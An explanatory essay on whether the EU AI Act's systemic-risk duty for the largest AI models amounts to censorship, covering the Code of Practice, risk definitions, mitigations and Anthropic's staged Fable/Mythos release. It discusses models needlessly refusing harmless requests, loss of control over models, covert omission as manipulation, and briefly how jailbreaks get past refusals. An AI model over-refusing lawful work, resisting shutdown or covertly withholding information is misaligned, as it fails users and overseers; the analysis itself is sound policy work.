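# Does the EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk amount to mandatory censorship of large AI models?

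## What does the AI Act require of the makers of the largest models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers companies that offer AI in the EU, including those based elsewhere. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI products. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, and the other two cover products with limited or minimal risk.

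A smaller part of the Act covers the models underneath those products. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, traces this part to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. EU lawmakers had meant to regulate only applications, but after the launch they added rules for the underlying models, with extra duties for the companies that make the most capable ones.

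Article 55 sets out those extra duties, including one to "assess and mitigate" what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Some free-speech advocates argue that such a loosely worded duty will push companies to suppress lawful content. Some lawmakers who negotiated the Act have the opposite complaint, that its application to speech-related risks is becoming too weak. Both complaints depend on who has to comply with Article 55 and what compliance involves.

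### Models and AI systems

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets through training. An AI system is a product or service built on a model. It adds an interface, standing instructions and often filters. ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT models behind it are general-purpose AI models.

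Article 55 applies to the model's provider, which is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. In its published answers on these rules, the European Commission says that "placing on the market" includes offering the model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or the provider's own app.

If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a model from the AI company Anthropic, the bank is the provider of an AI system, and the duties attached to the model normally stay with Anthropic. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model has the duties for both the model and the system, as PPC Land, a trade news site, notes in its summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

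The difference between model and system also helps explain two ways a chatbot can refuse a request. One is refusal training, which changes the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them, until it is likely to refuse them. The model keeps this behaviour wherever it is used, including in other companies' products, although further training can weaken it.

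The other is an output filter, which is separate software that checks the model's answers and blocks some of them. The filter is often a smaller model that classifies text as acceptable or unacceptable. The company running the chatbot can tighten, loosen or remove it without changing the main model. Someone who downloads the main model and runs it at home gets no filter unless they install one.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists refusal training and content filtering as separate examples of safeguards against AI-made sexual images of people who have not consented, although the two methods can look much the same to the user.

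### How a model comes under Article 55

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model usually gets that label because of its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train it. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission's guideline figure for counting a model as general-purpose is a hundred times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, combined with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

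A common rule of thumb gives a sense of scale. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just over the line. The count is cumulative, so fine-tuning (further training on additional data) and the generation of synthetic training data go into it as well as the main training run. Providers can work from records of hardware use or from the model's architecture. The guidelines allow an error margin of 30%, PPC Land reports, which is a good deal of room for a model close to the threshold.

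Once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or it becomes clear that it will, the provider must notify the Commission promptly, and within two weeks at the latest. The provider can use the notification to contest the label by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes, or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason.

According to the European Commission, the duties end only when it informs the provider that it has accepted the provider's argument, but if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A cautious company will therefore comply while it argues its case.

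The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Designation and the right to contest both correct for compute being a crude measure of what a model can do. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when the technology makes this necessary.

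Whether Article 55 applies to a company does not depend on the opinions its model expresses, so making the model blander would not exempt the company.

### The four duties

Providers of all general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, inform the developers who build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55(1), whose text is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

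- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of the results
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether the risks come from the model's development, its release or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) without undue delay
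- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack, including theft of the model.

The censorship dispute concerns the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Article 55 does not prescribe particular mitigation measures, list any subjects that models must avoid, or set an acceptable level of remaining risk. The Act also defines systemic risk broadly, including negative effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole".

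The critics have a point, because a company could not tell from this text alone when it had done enough to comply. But the same vagueness makes it hard to read the article as an instruction to filter anything, since slower release, restricted access and refusal training could all in principle count as mitigation, depending on the risk.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Companies can find more detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for the few that fall under Article 55.

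That chapter turns the brief duty to mitigate into a procedure, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes. A provider that signs the code must confirm a written framework for managing systemic risks within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It then identifies and analyses the risks, and decides whether they are acceptable using criteria it set and justified in the framework. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safety mitigations, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risks again. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release. The mitigations include filtering, refusal training and phased access.

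The Code is voluntary and has modest legal weight. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities start by assuming that it complies with its duties, to the extent that the standard covers them.

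The Code gives no such presumption. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's amendment describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes its conclusion. The Commission and the AI Board of member state representatives had already found this Code adequate. Following the Code therefore puts a company in a good position but does not give it immunity.

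The Commission's guidelines do not bind anyone either. They set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain to the Commission why they are adequate. This is important to the censorship question because, even if the Code demanded a particular filter, a company that objected could propose another way of dealing with the same risk, though the Commission might not accept it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Those benefits are a real incentive, but "forcing" is too strong,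 since a large American company has declined to sign without losing access to the EU market.

Kroet (2025) reported in August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it is in the same position as the others on Article 55 but has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

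Meta has not signed the Code either. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Article 55 still binds Meta as much as any other provider whose model has systemic risk, but refusing to sign changes how the company must prove compliance. Meta did sign a separate code in 2026, and the European Commission lists it among the signatories. That code covers the marking of AI-generated content and is unrelated to Article 55.

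The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed the next day. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but did not delay enforcement against model providers. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

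### Three meanings of "censorship"

People who disagree about whether Article 55 is censorship often mean different things by the word. They use it in at least three senses, and evidence that would settle the question for one sense does little to settle it for the others.

The plainest form of censorship is a public authority ordering a company to stop its model from producing particular lawful content, such as criticism of a government or a disputed claim about a medicine. An informal letter from a regulator can have the same effect if the company thinks it would be unwise to ignore it. To show that the AI Act involves this kind of censorship, a critic would have to point to a power to give such orders, or to a case in which officials used a more general power for that purpose.

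A rule can also amount to censorship without ordering it, if companies can comply only by suppressing lawful content. A law that fined a provider for every false statement its model made about an election would forbid no opinion. But nobody can build a model that never makes mistakes, so providers would have to block all questions about elections, losing the true answers along with the false ones. If a company has another way to comply but filters lawful opinion anyway, that may be a bad choice, but the law did not compel it.

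Plenty of technical information that could help someone cause harm is legal to publish. A model that refuses to explain it is therefore withholding lawful content, which may frustrate legitimate users such as chemistry teachers. But the free-speech objection to Article 55 is mainly about withholding political opinion, reporting or argument, which is a different matter.

Collateral censorship is the suppression of lawful speech by a company that fears liability for it. No official asks for it, and the company could have complied with the law without it. It happens because a harmful answer may bring the company an investigation and a fine, whereas a user who gets a needless refusal will usually just rephrase the question or give up. Vague duties make this worse, because a company that is unsure what the law requires will tend to suppress more than it has to.

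Finding out whether collateral censorship is happening requires measuring what models refuse, not just reading the Act. It also requires some reason to attribute the refusals to the Act, because companies worry about their reputations, their business customers and the laws of other countries too, and their models were refusing harmless requests well before August 2025.

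## Which risks count as systemic, and can lawful opinion be one of them?

Article 55 gives a company a reason to suppress an opinion only if that opinion can contribute to a systemic risk. Whether an opinion can do so depends on how the Act defines systemic risk and how the Code applies that definition.

### The definition in Article 3(65)

The definition is one long sentence, and a risk has to meet every condition in it.

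A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A skill that only the largest models had in 2024 may be common in small ones by 2026, and a risk that depends on it would then no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

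The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to "the society as a whole". The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market, which helps explain why the definition mentions the market. The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, which include freedom of expression and information.

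Lastly, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer, through the businesses that build on the model, to the people who use their products. A fault in the model can spread this way because it can turn up in every product that uses the model, unlike a fault in one chatbot's interface.

The Act separately defines "risk", in Article 3(2), as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Because a risk must involve possible harm, no text or image is a systemic risk in itself. A provider has to consider what harm could result if its model produces a given kind of material for anyone who requests it.

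### Recital 110

Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty or override an article.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks. Some have little to do with speech, such as major accidents, easier access to chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models. Others plainly involve speech, including negative effects on democratic processes, disinformation that threatens democratic values, and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

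The recital's reference to "false" content raises a free speech concern because it appears to cover some lawful speech. Most false statements are lawful in Europe. A person may say in public that the moon landings were staged or that the government invents its unemployment figures. But the recital only lists possible systemic risks, and false content must still meet the conditions in Article 3(65) to count as one.

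The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from March 2025, briefly describes systemic risks in narrower terms, as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. Its examples are weapons and loss of control, not speech.

### The two levels in the Code

In Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Appendix 1 of the Safety and Security chapter turns the definition of systemic risk into a two-level procedure.

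The upper level is a fixed list of four "specified systemic risks". Every signatory must assess all four for every model that falls under Article 55:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which includes making weapons significantly easier to develop
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks
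- harmful manipulation.

At the lower level, the provider compiles its own list of other risks that might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", which include major accidents and risks to public mental health and non-human welfare. Another example is "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The same sentence lists risks to freedom of expression and information.

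The provider then works out which of these risks are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must have three characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Other characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility and growth with the model's capabilities or reach, support treating a risk as systemic but are not enough without those three.

A signatory therefore has to consider hateful content, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The Code's glossary defines neither "hateful" nor "radicalising", and both words could cover lawful material, such as an angry pamphlet about immigration. A company that wants to avoid an argument with the AI Office may find it easier to treat such material as a problem than to explain why it isn't one.

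### Harmful manipulation and ordinary persuasion

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four specified risks that mainly concerns speech. The Code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make high-stakes decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition gives particular weight to long exchanges and to influence that people do not know about or cannot reasonably detect.

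Since persuasion is one of the listed means, true statements and honest opinions can be part of harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion in how someone uses those statements and opinions.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the best case for nuclear power and finds the answer convincing. The model has changed a belief, but the student asked for an argument, knew what it was and could check it elsewhere. Now suppose a political consultant uses a model to run 200,000 fake accounts. Each account befriends one voter, spends weeks learning what worries that person, and then steers the conversation towards not voting. Each message might be a lawful opinion on its own, but the campaign's planning, scale and concealment make it a clear case of harmful manipulation.

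A harder case is a campaign chatbot that discloses which party it represents and argues with each voter individually. It is strategic, targets a large population and personalises its arguments, but human volunteers do much the same when they canvass door to door. The definition gives no test for whether the chatbot "distorts" anyone's beliefs, so a cautious provider could treat all personalised political advocacy as suspect.

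### How the list changed

The final wording came out of eight months of drafting, during which the speech-related risks moved around a good deal.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, November 2024) had the broadest list of systemic risks. It would have required signatories to treat large-scale disinformation, misinformation and illegal discrimination as systemic. The harms it mentioned included "loss of trust in the media, and homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Free-speech advocates would have had good reason to object to the first of these, because accurate reporting about a newspaper's mistakes also reduces trust in the media.

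The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, no longer mentioned disinformation by name. It still listed large-scale manipulation, including election interference and "harmful distortions of public discourse". It also listed illegal discrimination, with a note that this excluded the lawful exercise of freedom of expression.

In March 2025, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the mandatory list to the four risks it has now. It moved discrimination to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration", which also covered freedom of expression, democratic processes and hateful or false content. The drafters said they wanted the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the other risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better,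 including the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.

Eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They came from four political groups, from the centre-right to the Greens, and included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. In the letter, which Meyer (2025) published in full in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, they complained that addressing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They insisted that "this was never the intention" of the deal and that a code of practice could not narrow a text the legislature had agreed.

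Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who signed the letter, objected to "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", according to DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

The lawmakers were right that a voluntary code cannot change the Act. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", so the code's drafters did not invent that criterion. This weakens the lawmakers' argument that capabilities matter only for deciding which models the rules cover, and that a provider of such a model must then address every risk to rights or society.

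The letter's warning about providers whose models "adopt more extreme political positions" will also trouble free-speech advocates, because extreme positions are usually lawful. The lawmakers seem to have had in mind companies that bias their own models for political ends, rather than users who ask for a polemic, but a regulator could easily confuse the two.

Civil society groups, including the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, supported the lawmakers in a letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They argued that the third draft had made the investigation of risks optional and let companies choose which ones to investigate. They also pointed out that most of the industry safety frameworks on which the draft was modelled did not meaningfully address human rights. Risks to freedom of expression were among those the draft had made optional, so a free-speech organisation had reason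 to ask that companies be required to investigate more risks.

Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, told Meyer that the letter made strong points about the law's scope. The final Code of July 2025 was a compromise that kept the mandatory list at four entries but now required signatories to draw on the other examples when looking for further risks. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and a colleague, Michael McNamara, welcomed this as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice.

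The drafters also rewrote the definition of harmful manipulation, and on this risk, at least, the third draft was safer for free speech than the final text. The third draft covered manipulation only if it made people take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The final text drops both conditions and covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour. Appendix 1 also has nothing like the second draft's note protecting lawful expression.

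### The narrow and the broad reading

The dispute over the drafts is essentially about the word "specific". As early as January 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) identified matching systemic risks to highly capable models as one of the law's difficulties.

On the narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it comes from a capability that only the most advanced models have. A small model that runs on a laptop can write an essay against abortion, so any harm attributed to the essay is not specific to advanced capabilities. This reading follows the literal wording of Article 3(65). It also makes practical sense, because Article 55 applies to only a handful of companies, and making them guard against something that hundreds of smaller models do equally well would achieve very little.

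The broad reading relies on the law's references to fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, defends this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT argues that the largest models make existing risks worse because so many products depend on them, and that the Act treats systemic risk as growing with reach as well as capability. It adds that the serious incidents a provider must report under Article 55 include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be odd to require a provider to report such breaches but never to look for the risk of them.

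CDT also disputes the assumption that risks to rights have nothing to do with capabilities. It cites research which found that larger models could understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a good reply on discrimination, but it does not help bring the abortion essay under Article 55, because the better essay that a more capable model may write is not a harm.

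The most natural reading of "specific" lies between these two, and treats a risk as specific when advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. The Code's definitions fit this reading, since they refer to "significantly lowering" barriers to weapons and "significantly enhancing" the capacity to persuade. If "specific" covered only harms that no lesser model could cause, harmful manipulation would hardly qualify, because small models can write propaganda too, and Recital 110's mention of false content would be hard to explain. If it covered any risk to rights, the words about capabilities would be redundant.

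The Commission has not adopted the narrowest reading either. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list risks to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk, alongside safety and loss of control.

### Five outputs

The table applies the middle reading to five things someone might ask a model to produce. For each, the question is whether the model's ability to produce such material for anyone who asks creates a systemic risk.

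| Output | Specific to advanced capabilities? | Significant harmful impact? | Can the harm spread at scale? | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay against abortion | No, small models can write it | No, argument in a public debate is not a harm | No harm to spread | None |
| Leaflet for a peaceful protest | No | No | No harm to spread | None |
| Mass-produced false voting information | Partly, if the model plans, tailors and runs the campaign | Yes, on elections | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
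| Help with making a dangerous pathogen | Yes, if it goes well beyond what a novice could find and use | Yes, on public health | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | Doubtful, small image models can make one | Yes, on privacy and dignity, if there are many victims | Yes | An example to consider |

The abortion essay does not count as a systemic risk, for two reasons. First, arguing that the law should change does not take away anyone's rights, though "fundamental rights" is a broad enough term that a hostile official might claim the essay threatens women's rights. An essay in favour of abortion would get the same treatment. Second, even if the official won that point, a small model can write the essay just as well, so the risk is not specific to the most capable models.

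Suppressing the protest leaflet would harm one of the interests that the definition protects, because peaceful assembly is a fundamental right. The leaflet could most easily be called a risk to "public security", since a march may block roads and some officials will see disorder in any large crowd. A leaflet that called for people to burn down a police station would be different, mainly because incitement to violence is generally illegal under other laws.

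With the false voting information, much depends on what the model contributes. It contributes little if someone writes one message giving the wrong election date and asks it to repeat the message a million times, but its capabilities matter a great deal if it finds out which voters are undecided, writes to each of them in their own language and answers their doubts. A chatbot's mistake about a polling station's closing time is not a strategic distortion. The provider might still have to consider the error as false content, because the Code lists a tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of systemic risk.

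The pathogen example is the most straightforward, but it does not extend to all information about viruses. A school-level explanation of how viruses copy themselves does not make it easier to make a weapon, but practical help with the steps where amateurs usually fail might, and more capable models are more dangerous in this respect. Article 55 can therefore give a provider reason to withhold even technical information that would be lawful to publish.

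Sexual deepfakes seriously harm the people they depict, and separate EU rules prohibit AI systems that make them, but it is doubtful that they count as a systemic risk under Article 55. So a provider cannot simply use a list of illegal outputs as its list of systemic risks.

Lawful opinion can be part of a systemic risk, but the opinion itself does not make the risk systemic. If the consultant used the anti-abortion essay as material for the 200,000 fake accounts, the risk would count as systemic. The same would be true if the consultant used essays in favour of abortion or messages about road tolls.

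### Is the category too vague?

In the most thorough criticism, *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of reducing it.

The Act identifies high-risk AI systems mostly through lists of products and uses, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications can check whether its product is listed. The Act's articles contain no such list for systemic risk. Carey notes that the definition of high-impact capabilities is circular, because it compares advanced models with the most advanced models, and that regulators can apply it only by looking back at models that already exist. He adds that the compute threshold does not indicate which harms the law is meant to prevent.

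He also compares the term with its use in finance, where a systemic risk is usually the risk that some institutions will fail and bring down others that depend on them, as in the 2008 crisis. The AI Act's version also covers models' effects on society at large, including on democracy, where the limits are much harder to draw.

Carey thinks it falls to private companies to fill the gap. Since they have most of the technical knowledge, he expects them to concentrate on risks they can measure. He cites the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights as an example, although the final Code partly reversed it.

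Some of these objections have decent replies. The compute threshold is there to select models and doesn't need to describe harms, since Article 3(65) does that. A fixed list of harms in the Act would have gone out of date quickly, and the four risks specified in the Code give companies much firmer guidance. When there is doubt, the Code's rule is to read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm, which should exclude far-fetched worries about a single leaflet.

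The replies are more convincing for weapons and cyberattacks than for speech. Writing just after the final text came out, Gil Gasiola (2025) hoped in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code would clarify obligations that were "subject to considerable vagueness". It largely does so for the four specified risks, but for hateful, radicalising or false content it gives examples without saying how serious or widespread the harm must be.

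No one else has clearly taken on the task either. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines, because the term has to mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. Judging by the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines that followed in July 2025 concentrate on which models and companies the rules cover.

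To count as systemic, a risk must meet all the conditions, none of which refers to a political viewpoint. A statement is therefore not a systemic risk merely because it is offensive, unpopular or wrong. Article 55 still bears on rights and democracy, because the definition mentions rights and the recital mentions both.

The AI Act does not specify how much worse an advanced model must make a risk for that risk to count as systemic, or when persuasion becomes distortion. The provider decides first, in its own risk assessment. The AI Office can disagree, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision. Collateral censorship is most likely before the Court rules, because providers then have to guess what the Act requires.

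### Models that withhold political information

The same tests apply to a model that refuses to answer questions. Suppose a provider trains its model to decline every question about corruption in a particular government. Tens of millions of people use the model, and thousands of businesses build on it.

Several parts of the Code support treating this as a risk. It lists risks to freedom of expression and information among its examples, and a tendency to "obscure sources of information" among possible sources of risk. In their March 2025 letter, the lawmakers also named restrictions on freedom of information among the harms providers could cause. The impact would be large, and the refusals would carry over into products built on the model.

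Refusing is again hard to call "specific" to the most capable models, because it is one of the easiest things to train a model to do, and a small model can do it as well as a large one. On the narrow reading, it is not enough to argue that refusals by the most capable models do more damage because people rely on those models more and check their answers less often. That is mostly an argument about reach.

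The case is much stronger if users can't tell that the model is withholding something. A user who gets an open refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. A user has no such warning if the model gives a fluent answer that leaves out the scandal and adjusts the omission to what that user already seems to know. Doing this deliberately to a large population could meet the definition of harmful manipulation, and it would rely on the abilities that set advanced models apart.

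If, under the broad reading, the AI Office counts false or hateful content as a systemic risk because of its effects on rights and society, to be consistent it should also count the mass withholding of lawful political information. A signatory that blocked all questions about elections would then have to consider that block as a possible risk in its assessment. On the narrow reading, both the abortion essay and the open refusal fall outside Article 55.

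## Does the duty to mitigate force providers to filter outputs?

The Code requires a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if the provider judges that risk unacceptable, and even then filtering outputs is one of several options. Whether the other options are good enough depends on the risk, and the answer is quite different for biological weapons than for political manipulation.

### From a risk to a decision

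Suppose a provider is about to offer a new model through its own chatbot. Under the Code by Samwald and colleagues, it must write scenarios describing how the harm from each systemic risk might come about. In one scenario, a person with some laboratory training might use the model to make a known toxin.

The provider then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and what rival models can do, and it tests the model itself. The tests can include question sets, attempts to break the safeguards, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. The provider uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

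Measure 4.1 covers how the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to decide. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people find ways round the safeguards. For other systemic risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit. The provider sets these criteria itself but has to justify them to the AI Office.

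Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives an example of such tiers. A model at the CB-1 tier could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty.

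These tiers are less exact than they sound. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with the next version of the model. Of 16 participants working on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. But no report from the exercise had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed the decision. With criteria this loose, a provider could decide that it needs no filter, or it could filter far more than necessary.

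Under Measure 4.2, the provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must mitigate them or restrict the model, and assess it again. A model therefore needs no filter for a risk that stays below the unacceptable tier.

### The eight examples in Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
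- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model or what comes out
- changing the model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse certain requests
- staging access, for example by admitting only vetted users at first
- giving other people tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- techniques that make it safer for AI agents to work together, such as ways of identifying them
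- other emerging techniques, such as ways to inspect a model's reasoning.

None of these is compulsory, because Measure 5.1 lists them only as examples. The Code's glossary treats anything that follows the word "including" as a minimum, but that rule applies to a different part of the measure, which calls for mitigations that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". A provider can choose its method, but the method must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, such as jailbreaking (wording a request to get past the safeguards).

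This requirement gives providers a stronger reason to use filters than the list alone does. Users can sometimes get round refusal training by presenting a dangerous request as part of a novel, or by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A separate filter that reads the model's answer may still recognise dangerous instructions, however the request was framed. A provider worried about a serious risk will often want both refusal training and a filter, so that an attacker has to defeat two safeguards.

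The Safety and Security chapter applies to models rather than AI systems, but filters can still count as mitigations. Recital (b) of the Code says providers should consider the software around a model because it affects how well the mitigations work. A company can therefore rely on a filter in its own chatbot, but it also has to consider customers who access the model in other ways.

The Code offers some protection against excessive filtering. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a provider blocked all discussion of vaccines to prevent people from making biological weapons, it would struggle to call the block necessary. But the Code has no procedure for users to complain about such a block, and it doesn't expressly require providers to count the harmless requests their filters stop.

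### Help with biological weapons

A hosted model runs on the provider's own servers, so the provider can see requests, change the safeguards at any time and close accounts. Suppose tests show that such a model has reached something like CB-1, and the provider looks for alternatives to filtering its answers or training it to refuse.

A provider could remove material about dangerous pathogens from the training data. This may help, but a capable model might work out some of the missing steps from general biology, or find them online if it has web access. Removing enough biology to prevent this would make the model much less useful to students and doctors.

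A provider could monitor accounts and close any that look suspicious. This works if a user needs many conversations before becoming dangerous. It is a poor main defence if one answer supplies the missing step, because the user still has that answer after losing the account.

A provider could also give others tools, such as software that helps synthetic DNA companies spot dangerous orders. The provider would then depend on those companies to use the software, and on the attacker to buy from one of them.

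Of these, only restricted access could plausibly meet the standard alone. A provider that offers its model only to laboratories it has checked may not need to block their questions about pathogens, but the public then can't use the model.

A provider that wants to offer such a model to everyone will, in practice, need refusals or filters for the most dangerous requests. Article 55 and the Code don't explicitly require them, but the other measures are too weak or come too late. This compels the provider to withhold some technical information, including information that would be lawful to publish. The provider doesn't have to withhold opinions about biological weapons or reporting on a laboratory accident, because neither helps anyone make a pathogen.

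### One model as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has tried both restricted access and filtering with the same family of models. Starting in early April 2026, it strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider release. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

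Anthropic repeated the arrangement in November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas. The Code's glossary treats versions with different safeguards as versions of one model, and the provider must describe the differences to the AI Office.

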